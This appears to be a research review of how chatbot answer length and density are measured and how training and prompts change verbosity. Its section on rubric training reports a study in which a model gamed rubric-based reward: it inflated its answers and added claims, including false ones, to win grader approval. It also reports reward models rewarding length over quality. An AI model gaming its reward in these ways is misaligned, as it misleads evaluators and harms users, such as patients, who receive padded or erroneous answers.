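The unit of length and cut-off answers also affected the scores. Answers to English questions were 52 percent shorter in Norwegian than in English when measured in words, but only 25 percent shorter in tokens. With equal numbers of keywords, the Norwegian answers would be about 2.1 times as dense per word but only 1.3 times as dense per token. Another 110 answers, mostly Norwegian, seem to have stopped mid-sentence, many probably because they hit a length limit. Cutting an answer off raises this score because it removes words but few keywords.

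Removing the limit of 30 would help, but longer texts reuse more of their vocabulary, so the count would probably still grow more slowly than the length. Any score that includes length in its formula needs similar caution, including the one in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, which penalises long answers.

### Shortening the answer

Redundancy measures estimate how much of a text is unnecessary. The simplest is the compression ratio, the size of a text file divided by its size after compression with a program such as zip. These programs replace repeated strings with short references to the first copy, so repetitive text has a high ratio. Shaib and colleagues use the ratio to measure repetition. It does not detect points repeated in different words, and longer texts tend to compress better because they contain more strings for the program to match.

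A language model can recognise paraphrases. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, had a model shorten an answer in three ways: by summarising it in new words, by selecting its most relevant sentences, and by deleting every unnecessary word. A second prompt asked whether each version kept the original meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score is the average share of the original length that remains:

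ConCISE = (length of summary + length of selected sentences + length of pruned text) / (3 × length of answer)

A score near 1 means the model removed little. The paper defines the three lengths as the number of words removed, which would give wordy answers higher scores, but its results make sense only with the definition used here. The formula also leaves out the result of the meaning check, so a version that lost an important fact would still count.

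If all three methods reduced the repetitive 39-word paragraph about Jupiter to "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system," the score would be 9/39, or 0.23. The paragraph of unrequested facts should score much higher, because removing any fact would change its meaning. A user who wanted only the planet's name would find both paragraphs too long, so ConCISE detects redundancy better than verbosity.

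Ghafari and colleagues tested the score on answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages. They had GPT-4o write a padded version of each answer, and three people rated the answers' conciseness on a five-point scale. The Spearman correlation between ConCISE and the human ratings ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which of four models shortened the answers. When people compared two answers, ConCISE scored the same one as more concise 90 to 94 percent of the time.

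These results are better than those from asking a model directly. Direct ratings correlated at −0.11 with human ratings, and direct comparisons matched the human choice only 39 percent of the time, worse than guessing. However, Ghafari and colleagues did not test ConCISE against a simple word count. They had told GPT-4o to make the padded versions notably longer, so always choosing the shorter answer might have done just as well.

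How much to shorten a text also depends on the subject. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, point out that financial disclosures and explanations for students can look redundant but still be necessary.

### How well people agree about density

People also disagree about density, which complicates using human ratings as the standard for these measures. Shaib and colleagues hired three professional copy-editors to mark problems in news articles and short answers to search queries. The editors used the label "density" for passages that use many words to say little. All three editors marked the same 55 texts.

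Two statistics measure their agreement beyond chance, and both equal 1 for perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.17 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.55. Kappa can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if the editors rarely disagree, and AC1 is less sensitive to this. The scores for each pair of editors show how uneven the agreement was:

| Editors | AC1 | Kappa | Texts with the density label |
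|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.94 | 0.37 | 7.3% |
| First and third | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49.1% |
| Second and third | 0.30 | 0.08 | 50.9% |

The first two editors rarely used the label, so they mostly agreed that it did not apply. The third used it far more often. The overall AC1 of 0.55 therefore does not show how much the editors disagreed about how much padding is too much. Still, across all the texts, the label was one of the strongest predictors of whether an editor called a text "slop", although not among the short search answers.

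GPT-5 did not reproduce the editors' judgments. When given instructions about density alone, it marked at least one passage in every news article in the test, while the editors marked passages in 32 percent of the articles. Only 26 percent of the text it marked overlapped with the editors' passages, and it found 8 percent of the text they had marked. The paper also reports an F1 of 0.90 for deciding which articles contain such passages. That does not fit the other figures, because marking every article when 32 percent qualify gives an F1 of about 0.48.

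Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict the overall "slop" label from word statistics. The best set of features, which described only grammar, scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, better than the set of standard automatic measures. Because this tested general quality, it provides little evidence about whether entropy or idea density matches people's judgments of density.

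### Checks for a density score

Anyone proposing a density score can test it by editing texts in ways that should have a known effect.

- **Length alone.** Joining two unrelated answers with similar scores should produce a text with about the same score, because both the information and the length have doubled.
- **Padding.** Adding filler should lower the score.
- **Repetition.** Adding a second copy of the text should lower the score, ideally by half, because only the length has doubled.

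| Measure | Unrelated answers joined | Filler added | Text repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | About the same | Falls for stock phrases, may rise for odd ones | Falls |
| Idea density | About the same | Can rise | Stays the same |
| Entity density | About the same if the names differ | Falls | Falls |
| Keyword density with a limit | Falls by about half | Falls | Falls |
| ConCISE | About the same | Falls | Falls if the model notices |

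*Expected results, inferred from how each measure works.*

Keyword density with a limit and 1 divided by the word count both pass the padding and repetition checks, even though the second contains no information about content. Only the length check shows the problem, which is that both scores fall even when the added text is useful.

A simpler first step is to calculate the correlation between the score and length on ordinary answers. A value near −1 means the score adds almost nothing to a word count. A moderate negative value is harder to interpret because long answers may contain more padding, and edited texts are then needed to tell whether the score reflects padding or only length. The repetition check should cover paraphrases as well as exact copies, since chatbots are more likely to repeat a point in new words than to print the same paragraph twice.

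## How training and instructions change length

Measuring the length and density of answers can't show why one model writes more than another, because models differ in size, training data and tuning all at once. Researchers can get closer to the cause by taking one model, changing only its training signal or its instructions, and measuring the effect on length and quality.

### How much of preference training was length

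In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains answers that a language model was prompted to make better or worse. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to increase the Llama model's reward.

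To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, the study grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the average rewards within each range. If training had only made the answers longer, these averages would have been the same before and after.

| Preferences | Tokens before and after | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
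|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

*Win rates are against the model before reinforcement learning, with language models as judges.*

On WebGPT, nearly all the extra reward came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the extra reward on Stack, perhaps because those answers were already close to the length limit.

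The last column comes from a second experiment, which replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-based reward for WebGPT had a target of 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 or 234 tokens would receive a reward of 0.5. Training with this reward worked about as well as training with the learned reward.

Length alone did not determine the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave 141 tokens but won only 48 percent. Training for length must have changed something else too, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the answers became more descriptive. The experiment shows that training with these reward models improved the chatbot little beyond what training with a crude length rule could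 achieve.

The reward models seem to be the main source of the problem. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model had apparently learned very little when it couldn't use length.

### A reward model that learns its own length bias

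A simple way to correct a reward model's length bias is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for every token. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that this assumes the bias grows linearly with length. Their three-stage method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the bias before correcting for it.

1. Train an ordinary reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and leave its length bias in place.
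2. Train a second, much smaller model that receives only an answer's length. Its output should correlate as strongly as possible with the first model's rewards, so it learns a curve showing how reward varies with length.
3. Continue training the reward model to favour the answers people preferred, while also reducing its correlation with the curve. Training switches between the two models every eight steps, so the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

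In the third stage, the reward model minimises

preference loss + |correlation between its reward and the reward predicted from length|

The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method with two base models. They used the ordinary and debiased reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained chatbots on those labels with direct preference optimisation.

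| | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, debiased | Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | Gemma 2 9B, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, longer answer preferred | 80.7% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Reward model accuracy, shorter answer preferred | 56.9% | 65.7% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Reward model accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.8% | 66.4% | 67.3% |
| Chatbot's average answer, characters | 1,089 | 757 | 1,135 | 773 |
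| Chatbot's raw win rate | 61.7% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| Chatbot's length-controlled win rate | 58.6% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 59.5% |

*Win rates are on AlpacaEval instructions, against the same base model before preference training.*

When people preferred the shorter of two answers, the ordinary Gemma reward model identified their choice slightly less often than guessing would. Debiasing corrected much of this problem and shortened the chatbots' answers by about 30 percent.

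The raw win rates are the most persuasive result because they usually favour long answers, yet they rose even though the answers got shorter. Qwen's gain of 5.6 points is fairly convincing. Gemma's gain of 1.8 points is about the size of the sampling error on 805 instructions, so it is safer to say that Gemma's answers became shorter without getting worse. Both chatbots also scored higher on MT-Bench.

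The method pushes the correlation between reward and length towards zero, so like other length corrections it may also remove some of the reward for real quality. Accuracy fell on pairs where the longer answer was better. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the model no longer using length as a shortcut, but some of the drop could be because the model became worse at recognising useful detail.

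*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar correction without retraining the reward model. The method estimates the average reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts it from each answer's reward. Suppose a long answer has a reward of 2.0 and answers of about that length average 1.6, while a short answer has a reward of 1.5 and answers of about that length average 0.9. The corrected rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the short answer wins. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, by an average of 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2.

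*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports signs of overcorrection in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues train a reward model to take length into account when the user has asked for a particular length, rather than treating it as always irrelevant. They keep an answer fixed and add a length limit to the request, so the model learns that the same answer fits one version of the request better than the other. They report better reward models and shorter chatbot answers.

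### Rewarding brevity only among good answers

Developers can also discourage length during reinforcement learning without changing the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut answers from 230 to 128 tokens, and the model still won 49 percent of comparisons with the standard version. The same change on RLCD cut answers only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the model won 41 percent of comparisons.

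*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that subtracting a length penalty from the reward hurt task performance at every strength tested, while multiplying the reward by a length factor did not. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* argues that the multiplicative method is also flawed because of the way many current training methods compare answers.

The model writes a group of answers to the same request. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose an answer has a reward of 0.62 and the group average is 0.60. If brevity bonuses for other answers raise the average to 0.65, training will discourage this answer even though its quality was above average and it received no direct penalty. With graded rewards, the multiplicative method reversed the direction of training for about 12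 percent of answers, averaged over three kinds of reward.

The paper's own method, QGLAS, first decides which answers are above average on quality alone. It then gives a bonus to the shorter answers in that group, and a smaller one when the good answers differ clearly in quality. A short, bad answer gains nothing. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash, the larger of two models in the experiment, were:

| Training | Instruction following | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average score | Average tokens |
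|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| Multiplicative length factor | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept 98 percent of the average gain from quality training while using 32 percent fewer tokens. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it kept 102 percent with a similar reduction. Without its safeguards, it kept 60 percent of the gain at about the same length, so how training rewarded brevity mattered a great deal.

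Instruction following got much worse, mostly because of the quality training itself, but this isn't visible in the average. The token counts include reasoning tokens, so they don't measure how much shorter the visible answers became.

### Longer answers from rubric training

Training on rubric scores can have the opposite effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to meet as many rubric criteria as possible on medical questions, with a second model grading its answers. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare answers from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it.

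With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of requests. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The grader used in this run agreed with the three judges on about 92 percent of criteria, so grading errors were probably not the main problem. The judges' ratings without the rubric show where the trained model got worse:

| | Before training | After training |
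|---|---|---|
| Average length, characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

*Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.*

The fall of 0.85 in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of the model's claims were wrong, because the judges' instructions based the score on the number of errors. A score of 5 meant one or two incorrect claims, and 3 meant three or four. An answer with one error in ten claims would score about 5, and an answer with three errors in thirty would score about 3, although both have the same error rate.

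Other results in the paper fit this explanation. As training progressed, among answers to the same request, those that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met. A patient who reads three false statements is still worse off than one who reads one, even if the longer answer also contains more true statements.

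Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is the cause. About 90 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a specific fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. They warn that their evidence for this is only correlational. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of the criteria and training again. They also trained only one model per configuration, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

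The same trained model also wrote longer answers on HealthBench. Average length rose from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the score rose from 21.2 to 30.8. OpenAI's length penalty for that test would deduct 8.2 points for the extra text, leaving a gain of 1.4. When the judges compared these answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model in 407 of the 718 pairs with a clear winner under both methods. The margin was much narrower than on the training rubrics, which put more weight on adding content.

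### Asking for shorter answers

Changing a model's instructions is far cheaper than retraining it. A developer can write "be concise" in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In 2025, OpenAI also introduced a verbosity setting with low, medium and high options alongside GPT-5.

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and found that "concise" was one of the four style words researchers most often put in prompts. They then tested 12 such words on GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered with a neutral prompt and with one that added a style instruction, such as "Please be concise in your response." Qwen3-8B judged which answer showed more of traits such as expertise and helpfulness.

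| Word in the prompt | Win rate on expertise | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 25.6% | 23.2% |
| Efficient | 37.8% | 33.8% |

*Averages over three models, against answers to the neutral prompt.*

These figures measure how expert an answer seems to a small judge model. Cho and colleagues did not control for length or check whether the concise answers were less accurate, so verbosity bias could explain much of the result. "Efficient" also produced shorter answers in most comparisons, but with a smaller penalty. This could mean that wording matters as well as length, or that "efficient" shortened the answers less.

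When Llama 3 was asked to be both concise and expert, its answers beat the neutral ones on expertise 71 percent of the time but on conciseness only 48 percent. Asking for expertise alone gave nearly the same figures, so adding "concise" to the prompt had essentially no effect.

The evidence of harm is stronger when a question contains a false assumption. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, includes questions built from satirical news and misleading forum posts. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins an election. No country had such a plan, so a good answer has to reject the premise.

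One experiment tested 17 models with either neutral system prompts or ones such as "Answer the question briefly", using several phrasings of each. The brief versions made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20 percent. The other six showed no significant effect.

*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's own account of the results, suggests that rebuttals need more space than direct answers. This is plausible, but a rebuttal can be as short as five words, such as "None, that story is satire." A request for a few words may instead signal that the user expects a name, making the model less likely to question the premise. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding "unless the question is mistaken" to the brief prompt while keeping the same word limit.

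Giskard's later test does not show whether newer models still have this problem. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that flagship models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were not significantly more accurate on facts than their predecessors from 18 months earlier, and that reasoning models were no better than others at noticing false premises. But the announcement gives no new comparison of brief and neutral prompts, so the evidence on brevity comes from models available by spring 2025.

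### Which reductions left quality intact

Two training methods, FiMi-RM and QGLAS, cut response length by about 30 percent with little or no loss in average scores. Both try to judge quality separately from length. Cruder methods did worse, including the multiplicative length factor and, on RLCD, rescaled rewards. A request for brevity applies to every answer, including those that need detail or a correction. On AlpacaEval, such a request lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by eight points, even after length control.

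This doesn't show that training is a safer way to shorten answers than prompting. An instruction to answer in a few words can remove far more than 30 percent of the text, and neither training study tested questions with false premises. A fair comparison would use training and prompting to shorten one model's answers by the same amount, then test both versions on the same factual questions, including misleading ones.

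Tuning alone can therefore make the answers of two versions of the same model differ in length by about 30 percent, even when the versions score about equally well. In the rubric results, tuning nearly tripled the length of the answers, and judges rated them as worse. A length difference of either size between two unrelated models is weak evidence about which is more capable.

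## Whether more capable models give shorter answers

Response length could be related to ability across many models even if it is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. Studies that compare dozens of models give some evidence on this, mostly for easy questions.

### YapBench

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, measures how much models write when a short answer is enough. It has 304 English prompts in three categories:

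- 60 unclear inputs, such as "help", a row of emoji or the bare number 42, where a good reply is a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement
- 126 factual questions with one short answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?"
- 118 requests for a single command or line of code, such as one that counts the lines in a file

For each prompt, Borisov and colleagues wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what that answer was. A response's score is its number of excess characters:

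excess = max(0, characters in the response − characters in the minimal answer)

"George Orwell" has 13 characters and "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so the full sentence has an excess of 12 characters. Formatting symbols don't count, and neither does reasoning text that the model returns separately. A model's result in each category is its median excess, which a few very long answers barely affect. Its overall score is the average of the three medians.

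| Model | Unclear inputs | Factual questions | One-line code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79 | 63 | 616 | 253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 196 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

*Median excess characters for six of the 76 entries, rounded.*

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early versions of ChatGPT, was the least verbose of the 76 models, and GLM-4.5 was the most verbose. The rankings changed a lot between categories. GPT-5 had the lowest excess on factual questions but wrote about 270 unneeded characters in reply to unclear inputs, while Grok 4.1 Fast did nearly the opposite. In reply to one unclear input, the number 42 by itself, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

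Newer models were slightly wordier. Among the 57 with a known release date, the correlation between date and overall score was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. The 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. Epoch AI has found much clearer growth in the length of answers to benchmark questions, but those questions are harder, and some of the added text may be useful work.

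The published table stops at models from the end of 2025.

### What YapBench can show about ability

Borisov and colleagues conclude that unnecessary length seems to come from post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and is not an inherent result of scale or competence. Their results support the second claim, since two of the strongest models in the test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the 11 least verbose.

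The evidence for the second part is indirect, because YapBench doesn't compare any model before and after post-training. Experiments that do, such as those by Singhal and colleagues, show that tuning can change length a great deal, but not that it explains the differences among these 76 entries.

YapBench also doesn't measure ability directly. Release date is a poor substitute, since developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, came out two years after GPT-4 but is not correspondingly more capable.

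The benchmark also doesn't check whether answers are correct. "Huxley" is a wrong answer to the question about *1984*, but it would score a perfect zero because it has fewer than 13 characters. Borisov and colleagues left out the check because they expected nearly any assistant to answer these prompts correctly. That seems reasonable for most of the list, but the prompts are therefore too easy to show how length relates to ability on harder work, where a better model may have more to include.

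Some models appear in the table twice, with and without a reasoning stage. The comparison is useful because reasoning usually makes a model better at hard problems without changing its underlying network. With reasoning, the excess in DeepSeek V3.2's visible answers fell from 426 characters to 215, Qwen-Plus's rose from 267 to 800, and Claude Opus 4.5's barely changed, from 97 to 99.

Longer factual answers are similarly mixed. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questions from five datasets and marked up 500 of the responses by hand. About 42 percent of the text was the core answer, 21 percent was helpful extra information, 18 percent was irrelevant, and most of the rest was explanation or politeness.

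The mix depended more on a model's family than on its size, which Poddar and colleagues take as a sign that training matters most. Size had no consistent effect on length either. Gemma 2 9B wrote less than Gemma 2 2B on four of the five datasets, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote about twice as much as Llama 3.2 3B on all five. Some of the longest outputs were probably malfunctions. Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens on questions about tweets whose reference answers averaged four, which suggests it was failing to stop rather than giving detailed answers.

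*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) tested eight recent models on open-ended requests about 28 topics and measured how well each response covered the arguments on its topic. Without a length limit, average response length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. Among responses of similar length, up to 500 words, the models covered the arguments about equally well, with a standard deviation across models below 3 percent. The wordier models were therefore not much better or worse at choosing what to include.

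### Longer answers as a sign of uncertainty

Other studies link wordy answers to weaker performance. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers had at most three words. They told every model to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if it could. They called it verbosity compensation when a model still gave an answer that could be shortened without losing meaning, by analogy with the way people hesitate and ramble when unsure. In practice, they counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbosity compensation.

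Some of these answers repeated the question, some listed several possibilities, and some were vague. One model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items.

Every model did this. Llama 3 70B did it least, in 13.6 percent of answers on average across five datasets, and GPT-4o did it in 29.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives 50.4 percent for GPT-4, but that figure matches GPT-4o's result on just one of the datasets. The paper's highest average, 74.2 percent for Mistral 7B, must be a mistake, because the model's five dataset results average 53.6 percent.

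Zhang and colleagues found that verbose answers were usually worse than concise ones. They scored answers by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. Averaged over the models, recall was between 9 and 20 points lower for verbose answers, depending on the dataset. Verbose answers scored lower in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, even though recall favours longer responses, which have more chances to include the right words.

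The models also seemed less certain when they wrote more. For three open models, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises with average surprisal. For a closed model, they measured how much its answers to the same question varied. Both measures were higher for longer answers. Their explanation is that when a model is unsure, no first word is clearly the most probable, so it picks a safe opening, such as restating the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence.

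The extra words may not have caused the errors, since a hard question can make an answer both longer and wrong. The three-token limit also penalises some good behaviour, because an honest "The passage does not say" counts as verbose and scores zero.

If a model's long answers are its uncertain ones, length can be an easily measured warning sign. Zhang and colleagues used length to decide when to pass a question from a weak model to a stronger one. In all three pairs of models they tried, this gave better answers at the same cost than passing on questions at random.

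### Worse answers and worse models

It is easy to slide from "a model's longer answers are its worse ones" to "wordier models are worse models". The first statement compares answers from the same model, and the second compares different models. Suppose two imaginary models answer the same 100 questions, and we split each model's answers into a shorter and a longer half:

| | Terse model | Wordy model |
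|---|---|---|
| Shorter half | 20 words, 70% correct | 100 words, 90% correct |
| Longer half | 60 words, 50% correct | 200 words, 80% correct |
| All answers | 40 words, 60% correct | 150 words, 85% correct |

Each model is less accurate when it writes more, perhaps because hard questions lead to longer answers. But the wordy model is much more accurate overall. It has more knowledge, and its developer also happened to give it a wordier style. Someone who chose the terse model because longer answers are more often wrong would get the less accurate model.

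Zhang and colleagues' own results contain a real case:

| | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were verbose | 13.6% | 29.4% |
| Recall, concise answers | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| Recall, verbose answers | 37.8 | 53.7 |
| Recall, all answers | 49.2 | 64.3 |

*Averages over the five datasets, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' figures.*

Both models did worse when they were verbose. GPT-4o was verbose about twice as often, yet even its verbose answers had slightly higher recall than Llama's concise ones. Part of GPT-4o's lead comes from its ability to read much longer documents than Llama 3 could. But it also led by 18 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions that doesn't involve long documents.

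This pair is an exception to a weak trend for stronger models to be verbose less often. With the Mistral figure corrected, the seven open models were verbose about 37 percent of the time, and the seven closed models, which were mostly stronger, 29 percent. Zhang and colleagues had told every model to be concise, so some of that difference may reflect how well the models follow instructions rather than how wordy they are by default.

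Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the gap between concise and verbose answers shrinks as models improve. They correlated the gap's relative size with the models' Chatbot Arena scores and got values between −0.34 and 0.09 on the five datasets. They call the negative correlations strong, but none is statistically significant, since with 14 models a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.53.

### Brevity limits and model size

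Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that limiting models to short answers helps large models more than small ones and can reverse which group ranks higher. This is the result we would expect if large models lose accuracy by writing too much.

Hakim first tested 31 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network), on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four larger models under three kinds of prompt: the ordinary prompt, one that asked for a brief answer (for example, under 50 words for a mathematics problem), and one that asked for the answer alone.

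| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

*Accuracy on the 115 selected problems. The small models' figures for the last two prompts follow from the leads that Hakim reports.*

The brief prompt cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26 points. It moved them from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead on the GSM8K mathematics problems, and from 27.3 points behind to 15.9 ahead on the science questions from MMLU. On BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, the prompt barely changed the gap.

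Hakim presents this as proof that large models have abilities that their wordiness hides. There are several reasons to doubt that.

The 115 problems were the ones on which large models had already done badly. Some of those failures would have come from quirks of the original prompt, so almost any new wording should bring the groups closer together. Hakim did not try the brief prompt on the 715 problems, out of 1,485, where large models did better, so we don't know whether it would help or hurt across a whole benchmark. The reversals are also small. They come from 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems, and a 7.7-point lead on GSM8K amounts to about 4 of the large models' 52 answers.

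The brief prompt affected the format of answers as well as their length. For multiple-choice problems, the ordinary prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:", while the brief prompt told the model to give the letter. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not find a clear choice, so a large model that explained the right answer without naming its letter could fail under the ordinary prompt and pass under the brief one. This may be why the biggest improvement came on ARC-Easy, a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, where the gap fell from 71.4 points to 18.8.

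Hakim checked 200 random responses and found that the program read 98.5 percent of them correctly. But choosing problems that large models failed would also tend to select misread responses. Asking for the letter in all three prompts would have avoided this.

Hakim also cut off every response at 512 tokens, which could make a long correct solution count as wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.08 percent with a cap of 8 tokens to 93.18 percent with a cap of 1,024, and most of the rise came between 256 and 512. But the large models' median response in Hakim's test was only 197 tokens, so the cap probably explains at most a minority of their failures.

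When a token cap limits answer length, rather than an instruction, a small model can score higher than a larger one. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) ran four open models on three benchmarks with seven caps, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, led at a cap of 512 tokens with 21.2 percent, against 13.6 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. At a cap of 1,024, the 70B model led with 40.9 percent.

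These caps also count reasoning tokens, so results under them are weak evidence of how long visible answers are. They mostly penalise models that use many tokens before reaching an answer. Even with 4,096 tokens, Qwen3 32B failed to finish 59.7 percent of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. On the competition problems in MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B had the highest overall score at that cap, but Qwen3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson argue that both rankings are legitimate, because some users need an answer within a fixed budget.

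Telling models to be brief doesn't make comparisons between them fair either. In *RECOM* (2026), five models answered Reddit questions with the same instruction to stay under 50 words. Their average answer lengths ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words, so the limit probably constrained some models much more than others.

### A fairer comparison

To test whether wordier models are worse, researchers would need to give many models the same tasks, with the same prompt and each model's default settings. The tasks should include easy questions, hard questions with checkable answers, and some requests that need detailed answers. Researchers should measure ability on a separate set of questions, so that the length of a model's answers doesn't also affect its ability score.

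The lengths should then come only from questions that all the models answered correctly and completely. If two models both write 40 words when they are right and 80 when they are wrong, one that is right 90 percent of the time averages 44 words, while one that is right half the time averages 60. The weaker model looks wordier, although both have the same style. Using only the questions that both answered correctly gives an average of 40 words for each. However, these questions will be easier than average, so the hard set has to be large.

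Researchers should also compare models from the same developer, because these are more likely to share training data and style guidelines. A simple regression could do this:

log(length) = developer's usual level + β × ability

Each developer gets its own baseline, so a company whose models tend to give long answers doesn't distort the result. A negative β would mean that a developer's more capable models give shorter answers. It wouldn't prove that greater capability causes shorter answers, since a company may tune its large and small models differently or give them different default verbosity settings.

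YapBench allows a rough version of this comparison, if nearly all the answers were correct, as Borisov and colleagues assume. Four families in its table have three sizes each:

| Family | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku) | 97 | 285 | 333 |
| GPT-5 (full, mini, nano) | 101 | 251 | 175 |
| GPT-4.1 (full, mini, nano) | 168 | 76 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite) | 540 | 211 | 476 |

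*Overall YapBench scores in excess characters, without optional reasoning.*

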